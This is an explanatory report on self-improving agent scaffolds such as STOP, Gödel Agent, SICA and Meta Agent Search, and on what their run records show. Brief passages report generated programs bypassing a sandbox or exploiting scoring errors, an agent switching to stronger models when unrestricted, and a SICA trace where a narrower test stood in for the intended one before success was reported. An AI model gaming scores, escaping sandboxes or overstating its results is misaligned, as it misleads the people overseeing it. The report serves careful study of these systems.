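# Self-improving agent scaffolds and what their run records show

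## What a self-improving scaffold is and what its run record contains

A self-improving scaffold is a program that uses a language model to rewrite code, some or all of which is its own. Researchers leave the model's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged and work on the software around it. Several groups have published such systems since 2023. A run leaves behind anywhere from a handful to a hundred program versions, usually with a test score for each, and these files are the main evidence of what happened.

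### The model, the scaffold and the evaluator

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used the word "scaffolding" for a program that makes several structured calls to a language model to get better outputs than one call would give. The word now has a broader meaning. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an agent as a model coupled to a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and note that many people now call the scaffold a harness. In the notation of *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent is a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. A run with a frozen model is then a sequence (θ, Σ₀), (θ, Σ₁), (θ, Σ₂) and so on.

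Some systems change both the scaffold and the weights, θ. *SIA* (2026), for example, improves the scaffold until the gains level off and then updates the weights. Keeping θ fixed helps anyone who later reads the files, because every difference that the run introduced between two versions is in code or text, which a person can read.

The appendix to *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a short scaffold that predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. The program joins an instruction (roughly, "be critical") to a review form and the paper's text, logs the combined prompt, sends it to the model, and logs the reply. It then searches the reply for a structured block and returns the field named "Decision", or "None" if it finds no such block. Everything except the model call is plain Python.

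Zhang and colleagues began their own runs with a simpler agent that lacked the final parsing step. It scored 0.0 on the held-out paper-review tasks because its answers were in the wrong format. They call this an interface failure and do not treat the score as a measure of the model's ability to review papers. A few lines of scaffold can therefore raise a score substantially without making the model any better at judging papers.

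The same program holds two alternative opening instructions, one telling the model to reject when unsure and one telling it to accept. Switching between them changes one line. A diff, the line-by-line difference between a program before and after an edit, shows the old line with a minus sign and the new one with a plus:

```
- reviewer_system_prompt = reviewer_system_prompt_neg
+ reviewer_system_prompt = reviewer_system_prompt_pos
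```

The evaluator is the code or benchmark that scores a program. Here it reports the share of predicted decisions that match the real ones. Most systems in this field work on programming tasks instead, and two benchmarks come up repeatedly.

SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a Python code repository and a GitHub report of a problem in it. The agent edits the repository, often in several files, and tests it cannot see check whether the problem is fixed. "Verified" means that people filtered the tasks to keep only solvable ones. Polyglot has exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Most require the agent to write a solution from scratch in a single file, and a task counts as solved only when every test passes. The public Polyglot leaderboard lets an agent see the test results once and try again, but the experiments in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025)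 allow only one attempt, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

### From proof to testing

The idea of a program that rewrites itself under a strict rule is older than language models. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical machine whose initial software *p* contains a routine for earning reward in some environment and a second routine that searches for proofs. The designer supplies axioms: formal statements about the hardware, the initial program, whatever is known of the environment, and the utility to maximise. A typical utility is the expected sum of future rewards,

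$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = now}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

where *s* is the machine's state, *Env* the state of the environment, *r*(τ) the reward at step τ, *T* the end of the machine's life, and μ the possibly unknown probability distribution behind the environment's responses.

The search routine produces pairs, each made of a candidate rewrite and a candidate proof. The machine carries out a rewrite only once it has proved that switching now gives higher utility than leaving *p* alone. Leaving *p* alone includes continuing the search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later, so the proof must also show that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber derives from this that any rewrite the machine adopts is globally optimal, relative to its axioms, its resources and its initial way of searching for proofs.

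He also notes that the machine must pass over some improvements because it cannot prove their value. Any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable (this is Gödel's theorem, which gives the machine its name). With finite time and memory, the machine must pass over many more improvements.

This second limit matters most for an agent that runs on a language model. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that proving a change beneficial is impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system. Their example is a coding agent that gains a tool for running tests. Whether even this helps depends on the task and how the model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody knows how to work out from a large model's weights how often it will fix a bug, and researchers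 who use a model through a provider's interface never see the weights at all. Zelikman and colleagues therefore treat the model as a randomised black box and do not try to prove that a rewrite is optimal. The DGM takes its name from the earlier Gödel machine but tests changes on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof.

Replacing proof with testing makes the record of a change weaker evidence that the change was an improvement. A Gödel machine that saved its proofs would have a complete argument for each rewrite, as reliable as the axioms behind it. A system that tests its changes records how many tasks in a sample each version solved on a particular run. That score is noisy, and it is weak evidence of how the version would do on other tasks or how later rewrites will turn out. In the DGM, a version's place in the collection doesn't show that it beat its parent either. A new version only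 has to compile and still be able to edit code to stay, because a weak version may lead to a strong one later.

### Three grades of self-reference

Systems called "self-improving" differ in how much of themselves they can change. The program that proposes or writes changes to an agent is the meta agent, and the main difference between systems is whether the meta agent is part of the code that changes. The *Hyperagents* appendix describes several designs in one notation, where *a*₀ is the initial agent, *a* is the agent chosen as parent, *a*′ is the child, and 𝒜 is the collection of earlier agents with their scores.

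With a fixed meta agent, the step is *a*′ = *a*₀.modify(*a*, 𝒜). The initial agent, *a*₀, does the editing in every round. The agents it produces may get better at their tasks, but this does not make *a*₀ a better editor.

In the DGM, a parent agent *a* produces a child *a*′ by modifying its own code: *a*′ = *a*.modify(*a*, *instruction*). The parent edits with the same code it is changing, so if an agent writes a better file editor in round ten, its descendants can use it from round eleven. The instruction, which specifies what to change, comes from a separate step that analyzes the parent's failures, and no agent in the run can alter that step. The design assumes that agents that score higher on coding tasks are also better at modifying their own code, as Zhang and colleagues state explicitly.

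When the improvement procedure is editable, the step becomes *a*′ = *a*.modify(*a*, 𝒜). The agent looks through the earlier results and decides what to work on, and the code that makes this decision is part of *a*. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same contrast as two update rules. In the conventional rule, π′ = *I*(π, *r*), a fixed procedure *I* uses the score *r* to improve the task-solving policy π. In the paper's own rule, (π′, *I*′) = *I*(π, *I*, *r*, *g*), where *g* is the goal, each step may return a new procedure along with a new policy.

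*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls systems of this last kind "fully open-ended", which is an overstatement. Even in Hyperagents, the agent cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the model or the number of rounds, and in the main experiments it cannot change how parents are chosen. Zhang and colleagues' reasons for these limits include safety and preventing gamed scores.

Some systems are hard to classify. STOP gives a program its own text to improve, including the prompt and the search strategy, so one could say that it edits its improvement procedure. But a fixed outer loop determines each time what the program must work on and how improvement is measured. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, in which the best agent so far reads the earlier results and picks an improvement without an outside diagnosis. The paper says that this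 eliminates the distinction between meta agent and target agent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) says more cautiously that self-improving coding agents "reduce" the separation, which seems the better wording.

AlphaEvolve is a different sort of borderline case. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a system that optimises programs for outside tasks, which alone does not make an agent self-evolving under the paper's definition. This report includes AlphaEvolve because its search leaves the same type of record as a self-improving scaffold.

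| System | Grade | What edits what |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS) | Fixed meta agent | An unchanging meta agent writes new agents |
| AlphaEvolve | Fixed meta agent | A model-driven search rewrites algorithms for outside problems |
| STOP | Self-editing, borderline | An "improver" program rewrites its own text |
| SICA | Self-editing, borderline | The best agent so far edits its own codebase |
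| DGM | Self-editing | An agent edits its own code on an outside instruction |
| Gödel Agent | Editable procedure | A running agent rewrites both its task code and its improvement code |
| Hyperagents | Editable procedure | One program contains the task solver and the meta agent, and edits both |

### An invented run of five agents

The run record is everything a run saves about itself: code versions, scores, parent links, prompts and logs. Its parts support different conclusions, which a small made-up case brings out. Suppose a run starts from a plain coding agent, agent 0, makes four more, and scores them on 60 tasks. The archive is the stored collection of agents with their scores, from which the run makes later ones:

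| Agent | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 of 60 | 20% |
| 1 | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| 2 | 11 of 60 | 18% |
| 3 | 20 of 60 | 33% |
| 4 | 3 of 10 | 30% |

Agent 3 has the top score, and a reader can run it again because the archive holds its code. Agent 4's percentage is almost as high, but the middle column shows that it attempted only ten tasks, because the budget ran out. When an agent drops out after a small first batch of tasks, *Hyperagents* scores it zero on all the rest. Under that rule, agent 4 would score 5%.

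Nothing in the table says which agent came from which. One might guess that the run made agent 3 from agent 1, the best one available at the time, and compare their code. The resulting diff would be an edit that nobody ever wrote. A lineage tree prevents the mistake by linking each agent to its parent:

```
agent 0 (12/60)
├── agent 1 (15/60)   view files by line range
│   └── agent 4 (3/10)   reworded prompt
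└── agent 2 (11/60)   retry when own tests fail
    └── agent 3 (20/60)   keep notes on failed attempts
```

The best agent came from two successive edits to agent 0. The first edit produced agent 2, which solved one task fewer than agent 0. If each task were an independent draw with a 20% chance of success, a score on 60 tasks would have a standard error of about five percentage points, so we cannot rank agents 0, 1 and 2 from these data.

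The tree does provide an ablation (a test with one component removed) of the latest edit, since agent 2 is agent 3 without the notes. It has no such comparison for the retry. That would require an agent with notes and no retry, but an agent that tries only once has no failed attempts to take notes on. The two edits may only help together, in which case there is no single right way to divide the gain between them. The tree may also leave out failed offspring. If the run discarded thirty of them while producing these five agents, as a system with the DGM's admission rule could, a reader of the tree would not know.

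A log is the step-by-step text of what an agent read, wrote and executed. For example, logs might show that agent 2 tried the same wrong fix three times on one task, that a model read the transcript and proposed keeping notes on failed attempts, and that agent 2 then wrote the function to do so. These logs give a good account of where the edit came from, but the model's stated reason is also generated text and may not be what produced the edit.

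A log also cannot show how agent 3 would have done without its notes, but it can sometimes rule out an explanation. Agent 3 solved at least nine tasks that agent 2 did not. If the notes function did not run on any of them, the notes are unlikely to be the reason agent 3 solved them.

### Origin and effect

Every change in such a record has an origin and an effect to establish. The origin is the chain from the evidence that prompted the edit, through the proposal, to the code written, and sufficiently complete logs can come close to settling it. The effect is the difference in performance caused by the edit itself, rather than by noise, selection or other edits. Measuring it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the edit, which usually takes further runs.

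*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* notes that inspecting a modified scaffold before any test shows how it is implemented but does not establish what the agent can do. Zhou and colleagues ask for the updated agent to be compared with a frozen one on held-out tasks under matched conditions, with regressions and costs reported beside the gains. They also warn against using related tasks to prompt the edits, pick the winner and report the result, because adaptation to the evaluator can then be mistaken for general progress. The invented run has this defect, since agent 3 is called "the best" for scoring highest on the same 60 tasks that produced its 33%, and that figure probably overstates its ability.

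Showing where an edit came from and showing whether it helps require separate evidence. The run record could fully document the origin of Agent 2's retry even if its effect can't be distinguished from zero. A careful ablation could also show that some other edit helps, even if the run never saved the prompt that led to it.

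## A chain of versions: the Self-Taught Optimizer, Gödel Agent and the Self-Improving Coding Agent

The simplest record a run can leave is a chain of versions, each made from the previous one and saved with its code and usually a score. STOP produces this kind of record. Gödel Agent also produces a chain, but holds it in the memory of a running program, where much of it can be lost. SICA numbers its versions in sequence, but each new one starts from the best version so far, which may not be the latest.

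### How the Self-Taught Optimizer works

STOP works on programs that Zelikman and colleagues call improvers. An improver *I* receives a task and access to the language model *L*. The task consists of a starting solution *s*, which is also a program, and a utility *u*, which scores solutions. The improver returns a new solution, *s*′ = *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*), ideally with a much higher score. It gets the utility both as a function it can call and as a text description it can paste into a prompt.

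A run starts from a short hand-written program, the seed improver *I*₀. The program gives the model the current solution and a description of how solutions are scored, prompts it for several better versions, scores each one and returns the best.

To improve an improver, STOP needs a way of scoring improvers. It uses the meta-utility, which is the average score an improver reaches on a set *D* of ordinary "downstream" tasks:

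$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u(I(u, s, L))$$

An improver is a program, and it now has a score, so an improver can work on it like any other solution. STOP has each improver work on itself:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

The first round goes like this:

1. STOP gives the seed its own source code as the solution to improve, with the meta-utility as the score.
2. The seed puts the code and the description of the meta-utility into a prompt and asks GPT-4 for better versions. Each reply is a candidate improver.
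3. The meta-utility tests each candidate on an ordinary problem. The candidate takes a poor solution to that problem, asks GPT-4 for better ones and returns the best it finds. The meta-utility repeats this several times and averages the scores.
4. The seed returns the candidate with the highest average. This is *I*₁.

In the second round, *I*₁ receives its own code and tries to improve it using its own search method. For example, if *I*₁ works by keeping its three best attempts and refining them, it searches for *I*₂ the same way.

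Each round takes many model calls and passes on a single program. The meta-utility code in the paper's appendix allows 25 evaluations, each of which runs the candidate five times. Each run can draw up to 25 replies, for a maximum of 3,125. Zelikman and colleagues report about 3,000 GPT-4 calls per round, which is consistent with that limit.

The score measures an improver's skill at ordinary problems. STOP never directly tests whether an improver is good at improving improvers, so the design relies on the two skills being correlated.

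### Results with GPT-4 and with weaker models

The main experiment used a problem called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits with a label, which is 1 if a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. A few labels are wrong. A solution has to use 100 examples to predict the labels of 20 new strings. Guessing gets half right on average.

Zelikman and colleagues ran STOP five times with a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and tested the improvers on 50 fresh instances of the problem. The average score started at about 61% with the seed and rose over the first three rounds. A hand-written alternative, which repeatedly improves its best solution, reached 64.2%. It is a fairer baseline than the seed because it makes as many calls as the rules allow.

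Within a single run, the score could fall from one round to the next. The model's replies vary, so the same improver can get different scores when tested twice. An improver that does better on parity problems may also be worse at rewriting itself, which makes the next version worse.

The paper's appendix has a theorem about how far a score on *n* training tasks can stray from the expected score on new tasks of the same kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is below

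$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(l \ln|\Sigma| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}$$

for every improver of up to *l* characters, where |Σ| is the number of different characters available. The tasks must be independent draws, and the theorem needs a great many of them. For programs of up to 2,000 characters and an alphabet of 100, keeping the gap below 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 920,000 tasks. The experiment used five identical copies of one task. The evidence that the gains carry over therefore comes from the fresh test instances, and the theorem adds very little.

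A second experiment took one of the better improvers, produced by four rounds on the parity problem, and applied it to five other problems without further changes:

| Problem | Starting solution | Seed improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3SAT (satisfying a logical formula) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
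| Maxcut (splitting a graph in two) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved program beat the seed on all five tasks, though only slightly on quadratic assignment. Some of the gain may come from more attempts, because the seed requests one batch of candidates while the improved program requests a full batch at each of three temperatures (settings for how random the model's output is). The parity experiment included a baseline that used the full call budget, but the transfer experiment compared the improved program only with the seed.

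The same code has a step, labelled as a dynamic adjustment, that recalculates the temperatures from the scores. The step has no useful effect because the loop keeps working through the original three values. Having each version's source lets a reader rule out this step as a cause of the gains without running the code.

Weaker models did badly. Only three of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 (12%) gained at least 3%, and average performance fell. In a single chain, one bad version can end all further improvement. The loop sometimes selected an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged. When run on its own code, this improver returned the same code, so the chain stopped changing for good. Performance with the open model Mixtral declined more slowly, largely because its edits were small and harmless, such as caching or better documentation.

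According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), rewriting the scaffold helps only as far as the frozen model allows, and STOP is one case of this general limit. The GPT-3.5 runs are consistent with this, but they are better evidence of a more specific problem, which is that GPT-3.5 often proposed sensible ideas and then wrote code that was too simple or wrong.

### What STOP wrote, and what its chain omits

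GPT-4 proposed many search strategies for the improver. The most common was beam search, which keeps the best few attempts and develops each of them. Another favourite was the genetic algorithm, often in a form that could hardly work: the program "mutated" code by changing random letters, or glued the top of one program to the bottom of another. A few versions sensibly asked the language model to write the mutations. Other proposals revised one function at a time. One used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution early on to avoid getting stuck. (A small share bypassed a sandbox or exploited scoring errors, which the section on misleading scores covers.)

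Zelikman and colleagues note that STOP did not select all of these programs as improvements and that some came from an earlier seed, so the programs are not a history of any run. The presence of simulated annealing in the paper's appendix, for example, does not establish that any later improver descended from it.

The paper does describe the order of changes in one ten-round run. The first edit made the temperature depend on the number of calls. The second made the search stop early when it made no progress, and varied the number of messages per call. The improver did not begin alternating between exploring new ideas and refining good ones until the seventh round, and in the eighth it began tracking which worked better. A diff between the seed and the final program would show all these changes, but not that they were made in separate rounds. In general, the researchers found that later rounds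 polished existing ideas and produced fewer new ones.

The chain omits the candidates that lost, and their number affects how to read the winner's score. Suppose a round tests 25 equally good candidates, and each score has a standard error of two percentage points. The highest score will on average be about four points above the true level. A reader who sees only the winner cannot correct for this. Retesting the winner on fresh instances removes the bias from the reported score, but the loop has still picked the winner by its original, noisy score. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes a later system, AIDE², that keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation.

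A chain also gives each version only one child. If *I*₃ was a mistake, every later improver still descends from it, and there is no record of what a different edit to *I*₂ would have led to. Zelikman and colleagues list the single surviving improver as a limitation and suggest that keeping a population might help. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a population, and its developers later tested it against a greedy variant.

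### Gödel Agent: edits to a running program

Yin and colleagues let an agent change its own code while the code is running. They use monkey patching, in which a Python program replaces its own functions and classes in memory without changing the source file.

Gödel Agent's main function calls itself repeatedly. At each call, GPT-4o receives the goal, the agent's current code and its latest score. It can then read the code, test the current solver on validation questions, replace code, or call the main function again. The next call runs whatever code is then in memory, including any patches to the improvement code itself. If an action causes an error, the agent drops the rest of its plan and includes the error message in the next step.

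In the experiments, GPT-4o wrote the patches while the solver ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. The solver started from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step. Yin and colleagues ran six independent cycles for each task, with at most 30 iterations each. A full cycle across all four tasks cost about $15, against about $300 for Meta Agent Search, the method with a fixed meta agent from the ADAS paper. The scores below are percentages, with 95% confidence intervals for the two automated methods:

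| Task | Chain of thought | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent | Gödel Agent, no restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 64.2 | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 80.9 ± 0.8 | 90.5 |
| MGSM (multilingual arithmetic) | 28.0 | 53.4 ± 3.5 | 64.2 ± 3.4 | 90.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.4 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 70.9 ± 3.1 | 87.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 | 34.9 ± 3.3 | 55.7 |

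Gödel Agent clearly beat Meta Agent Search only on MGSM. On the other three tasks the intervals overlap.

The much higher scores in the last column come mostly from stronger models, not a better scaffold. Without restrictions, the agent began sending questions to models such as GPT-4o. The published solvers name the model they call in an ordinary line of code, so a saved diff would show the change of model. A reader who saw only the scores could mistake the switch for a much better scaffold design.

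The paper also reports 100 trials on MGSM, of which 92% had a temporary drop in performance, 14% ended with a solver worse than the initial one, and 4% terminated unexpectedly. The terminations typically followed an edit to the agent's own improvement code that left it unable to make further edits. A single published chain from a successful trial would not show these rates.

Yin and colleagues tested the agent's starting tools by removing them one at a time. The MGSM score fell from 64.2% to 49.4% without error handling, and to 50.8% without the step that lets the agent think before acting. Removing the tool for running code lowered it by 7.1 points, and removing the one for calling a model lowered it by 3.8. These ablations measure the value of what the researchers supplied at the start, not of any edit the agent made.

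The paper prints the MGSM solver at iterations 6, 14 and 20 of one run. The solver at iteration 6 does not call a language model. It collects numbers written as digits, looks for English words such as "total" or "less", and adds, subtracts or multiplies depending on which it finds. If it finds no keyword, it answers 0. MGSM consists of word problems in several languages, so this is unlikely to have worked well, although Yin and colleagues present it as a sign that the agent understood mathematical tasks. By iteration 14 the solver calls GPT-3.5 again, with examples and instructions to check the arithmetic. The code at iteration 20 includes a comment about a "rabbit-proof syntax tactline" and a prompt that is close to meaningless. The listings don't include scores, so they don't show which changes helped.

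The agent's explanations may also be unreliable. In one analysis, it attributes a score of 45% partly to the solver requiring whole-number answers. But the best MGSM solver in the same appendix has the same requirement, though the analysis may come from a different run.

A more basic problem is that the patches exist only in memory, so when the process ends, the source file still contains the original agent. Anyone who wants the chain of versions has to save it during the run, by writing out every patch or keeping the full exchange with GPT-4o. The solver's text may not be enough to run it again, because the agent's instructions also let it create objects in the running environment, such as prompts, for the solver to use. A saved function that relies on a lost prompt will behave differently or fail.

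*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* points out that an auditor who checks only whether the model changed will miss every change to the scaffold. With Gödel Agent, an auditor who also checks the files on disk could still miss scaffold changes. *POLARIS*, a successor for small models, instead makes small patches that persist in the agent's policy and that a person can audit.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

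SICA is a general coding agent that edits files, runs commands and passes parts of a job to sub-agents. The version with the highest utility so far writes the next one. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classes this as real reuse because revised agents write the later edits, but notes that the rule for selecting versions from the archive stays fixed.

"Best" does not mean most accurate. Robeyns and colleagues combine accuracy, cost and time:

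$$U = 0.5\,p_{score} + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{p_{cost}}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{p_{time}}{300\,\text{s}}\right)\right)$$

A problem that runs into the 300-second limit gets half the utility.

The main run made 15 new versions and cost about $7,000. Most of the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini as a reasoning sub-agent. The benchmarks were 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 competition-style problems from LiveCodeBench, and two sets built for the project: reproducing a file edit, and finding where a codebase defines a given symbol. All scores here are percentages:

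| Version | Edit | File editing | Symbol location | SWE-bench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (starting agent) | 82 | 35 | 17 | 65 |
| 1 | Smart editor | 87 | 32 | 14 | 62 |
| 2 | Quick overwrite tool | 92 | 31 | 17 | 58 |
| 3 | Diff-based editing | 82 | 33 | 22 | 64 |
| 4 | Simpler tests for the diff verifier | 88 | 31 | 38 | 54 |
| 5 | Code context summarizer | 89 | 31 | 30 | 59 |
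| 6 | Input normalizer for the editor | 96 | 31 | 37 | 64 |
| 7 | Edit verification | 92 | 35 | 33 | 58 |
| 8 | Shorter diff output | 93 | 33 | 27 | 64 |
| 9 | Symbol locator using parsed code | 88 | 40 | 47 | 61 |
| 10 | Routing for file-editing tasks | 87 | 41 | 46 | 66 |
| 11 | File-size threshold | 89 | 43 | 44 | 70 |
| 12 | Hybrid symbol locator | 91 | 38 | 44 | 64 |
| 13 | Context-sensitive diff shortening | 86 | 40 | 27 | 61 |
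| 14 | Faster parsing in the hybrid locator | 94 | 34 | 53 | 67 |
| 15 | (not in the published list of edits) | 91 | 40 | 51 | 71 |

The rise on SWE-bench from 17% to 53% is unlikely to be due to chance. It is about four standard errors for samples of 50 tasks, though picking the best of 16 versions inflates the final score. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the five-minute limit probably lowered the starting score, and that much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper file editing, which counts for less in ordinary SWE-bench scores.

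Single steps are much harder to interpret. Version 4 scores 16 points higher than version 3 on SWE-bench, but the edit listed for it simplified some tests to make the code easier to maintain. It is hard to see how that would help an agent fix bugs. It is also unclear how the percentages were calculated. If each of the 50 tasks counted once as solved or unsolved, every percentage would be even, but 17, 47 and 53 are odd. The table gives no counts that would explain them.

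Of the 14 edits in the list, ten concern file editing and four concern finding or summarising code. None adds a new way of diagnosing a bug. *SIA* describes this as the usual pattern for scaffold editing, where changes improve parsing, retries and similar engineering but rarely add reasoning about the subject that the model could not already do.

A second SICA run, on mathematics (AIME 2024) and science (GPQA Diamond) questions, supports that view, as it brought little improvement. At its high-effort setting, the o3-mini model alone scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA, while the whole agent averaged 76%. In many runs the main agent just forwarded the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some added reasoning components interrupted the model's own chain of thought and made it worse.

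SICA's 53% often appears next to the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50%, as in a table by Zhou and colleagues. The two systems were tested on different subsets of SWE-bench Verified, so the three-point difference doesn't show which is better. Both figures are also old. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* cites a later result of 78.3% with a newer model on a 60-task subset.

SICA keeps much fuller records than STOP. Failed versions stay in the archive, where later agents can read about them, and each agent updates a change log. The paper prints a trace of one self-edit. A sub-agent compares earlier versions, looks at the best and worst problems, and recommends a feature. A second sub-agent writes it, fixes a failing test and records the change. A third tries to check the feature by running the complete agent, but the command fails after two minutes. That sub-agent then writes a smaller script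 that tests the feature directly, and the test passes. The main agent reports success. A change log might record only that testing succeeded, but the trace shows that the test that passed was narrower than the one first tried.

Keeping the failures did not stop the agent from repeating itself. Robeyns and colleagues found that early ideas heavily influenced later ones, and that a poor first idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, could lower the quality of the ideas that followed. Runs from the same starting agent could therefore differ greatly, and the main run is only one of them.

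### When version 14 does not come from version 13

The SICA table lists versions in the order they were created, which makes it look like a chain, but it doesn't show each version's parent or the utilities used to choose that parent.

The published averages give estimated utilities of about 0.670 for version 12, 0.667 for version 10 and 0.63 for version 13, if the four benchmarks are weighted equally and the timeout penalty is ignored. Version 14 changed the hybrid symbol locator, which first appeared in version 12, so its parent cannot be version 10 and is most likely version 12.

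The version in row 14 scored 53% on SWE-bench, compared with 44% for its probable parent, a difference of about one standard error. The larger jump, from 27% in row 13, is a comparison with a version it probably wasn't built from.

Version 4 is a similar case. It had the best SWE-bench score up to then, 38%, but it was also the most expensive version of the run, at $2.70 per problem. Its estimated utility is 0.57, against 0.60 for version 3. Version 5 was therefore probably built from version 3, which would mean that its 30% score is not a drop from version 4's.

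The estimate is too rough to identify the parent of version 15, since versions 12 and 14 are only about 0.01 apart. A table column listing each version's parent would have identified it.

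## An archive of designs: Automated Design of Agentic Systems and AlphaEvolve

Every SICA version has a single parent. Other systems keep an archive of earlier programs and show the model several of them when it writes the next one, so a new program may draw on many predecessors. Two of the best known are Meta Agent Search, which designs agents, and AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind built to improve algorithms. In both, the main search program stays the same throughout.

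### How Meta Agent Search works

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) proposed a research area of the same name (ADAS) and an early method for it, Meta Agent Search. Most earlier methods of this kind searched only over the wording of prompts. Meta Agent Search searches over Python code, which can in principle express any agent, including new workflows and uses of tools.

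In practice the meta agent writes one function, `forward`, which receives a task and returns an answer. A framework of under 100 lines handles model calls and the formatting of prompts. A run goes as follows:

1. The researchers usually start the archive with hand-designed agents, such as chain-of-thought and Self-Refine, which has a model criticise and revise its own answer.
2. The meta agent, GPT-4o, receives the framework code, a description of the task and the whole archive. The prompt asks it for an "interestingly new" agent that scores well. It writes out an idea and then the code.
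3. The meta agent reviews its proposal twice. In the first review it compares the design with the archive, looks for mistakes and suggests improvements. If the design is too similar to an earlier one, it can propose another. In the second it checks the code against a list of common errors.
4. The evaluator runs the new agent on validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent sees the error message and repairs the code, up to five times.
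5. The search program adds the agent and its score to the archive and begins the next iteration.

The discovered agents run on the cheaper GPT-3.5. The published algorithm sets no minimum score for entering the archive, so weak designs stay available as a source of ideas.

### What an archive entry contains

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `thought` | The meta agent's reasoning about what to try, the idea, and the steps for implementing it |
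| `name` | A name that the meta agent makes up |
| `code` | The complete `forward` function |
| Scores | The agent's results on the validation questions |

None of these fields lists the earlier designs that the new one drew on. The `thought` text may mention some, since the prompt instructs the meta agent to learn from the archive, but the output format doesn't require it. The `thought` may also no longer match the code after several repairs. When code crashes, the prompt in effect instructs the meta agent to repeat its previous `thought` unchanged and put its reasoning about the bug in a separate field.

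The order of the entries rules out some influences, because a design cannot draw on a later one. But a late design could still draw on many earlier ones. At the start of the last iteration of one 25-iteration run, the archive could already hold 29 designs, five made by hand and 24 discovered during the run.

### Benchmark scores and transfer

Hu and colleagues ran a separate 30-iteration search for each of the four benchmarks on which Yin and colleagues later tested Gödel Agent. The table gives test scores in percent, with 95% confidence intervals. OPRO, the prompt-optimisation method, changes only the wording of prompts.

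| Task | Best hand-designed agent | Prompt optimisation | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 65.8 ± 0.9 | 69.1 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 |
| MGSM (arithmetic) | 39.0 ± 3.4 | 30.6 ± 3.2 | 53.4 ± 3.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.9 ± 3.2 | 67.6 ± 3.2 | 69.6 ± 3.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 31.6 ± 3.2 | 32.9 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 |

The gains on reading and arithmetic are large, and better wording alone did not produce them. On the other two tasks, the intervals overlap. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacks the knowledge to answer many of the questions in those tasks, and a better scaffold cannot supply that knowledge.

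Hu and colleagues also ran the search from an empty archive. The discovered agents still beat every hand-designed one on all four tasks, so the method doesn't depend on good starting designs. On arithmetic, the search from an empty archive did better than the search from the full one. They suggest that the hand-designed agents had narrowed the search, though a difference between two searches could also be chance.

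Agents discovered on MGSM transferred well to other arithmetic benchmarks. On GSM8K, the best of them scored 69.5%, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent. On GSM-Hard, the corresponding scores were 31.2% and 18.0%. One discovered agent also reached 71.9% on DROP, a reading task. The search never used these benchmarks, so the scores are good evidence of transfer. On GPQA, however, the best of the three transferred agents scored 29.9%, slightly below Self-Refine's 31.6%.

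The results on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, are weaker evidence. On 60 small test puzzles from the easy public set, the best discovered agent solved 13.7% and the best hand-designed one solved 8.0%. The difference is about three puzzles, and the confidence intervals overlap. Hu and colleagues also tested every discovered agent on these puzzles and picked the three most accurate, which probably inflates their scores.

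Hu and colleagues then ran the same three agents on other models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent that had ranked first on GPT-3.5 scored 38.7%, just below the hand-designed Self-Refine at 39.3%, while the agent that had ranked third scored 48.3%. The first result is an exception to their claim that the discovered agents consistently beat hand-designed ones across models. Each score in the archive comes from running a design on a particular model, and the ranking can change on another model.

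### One design traced through the archive

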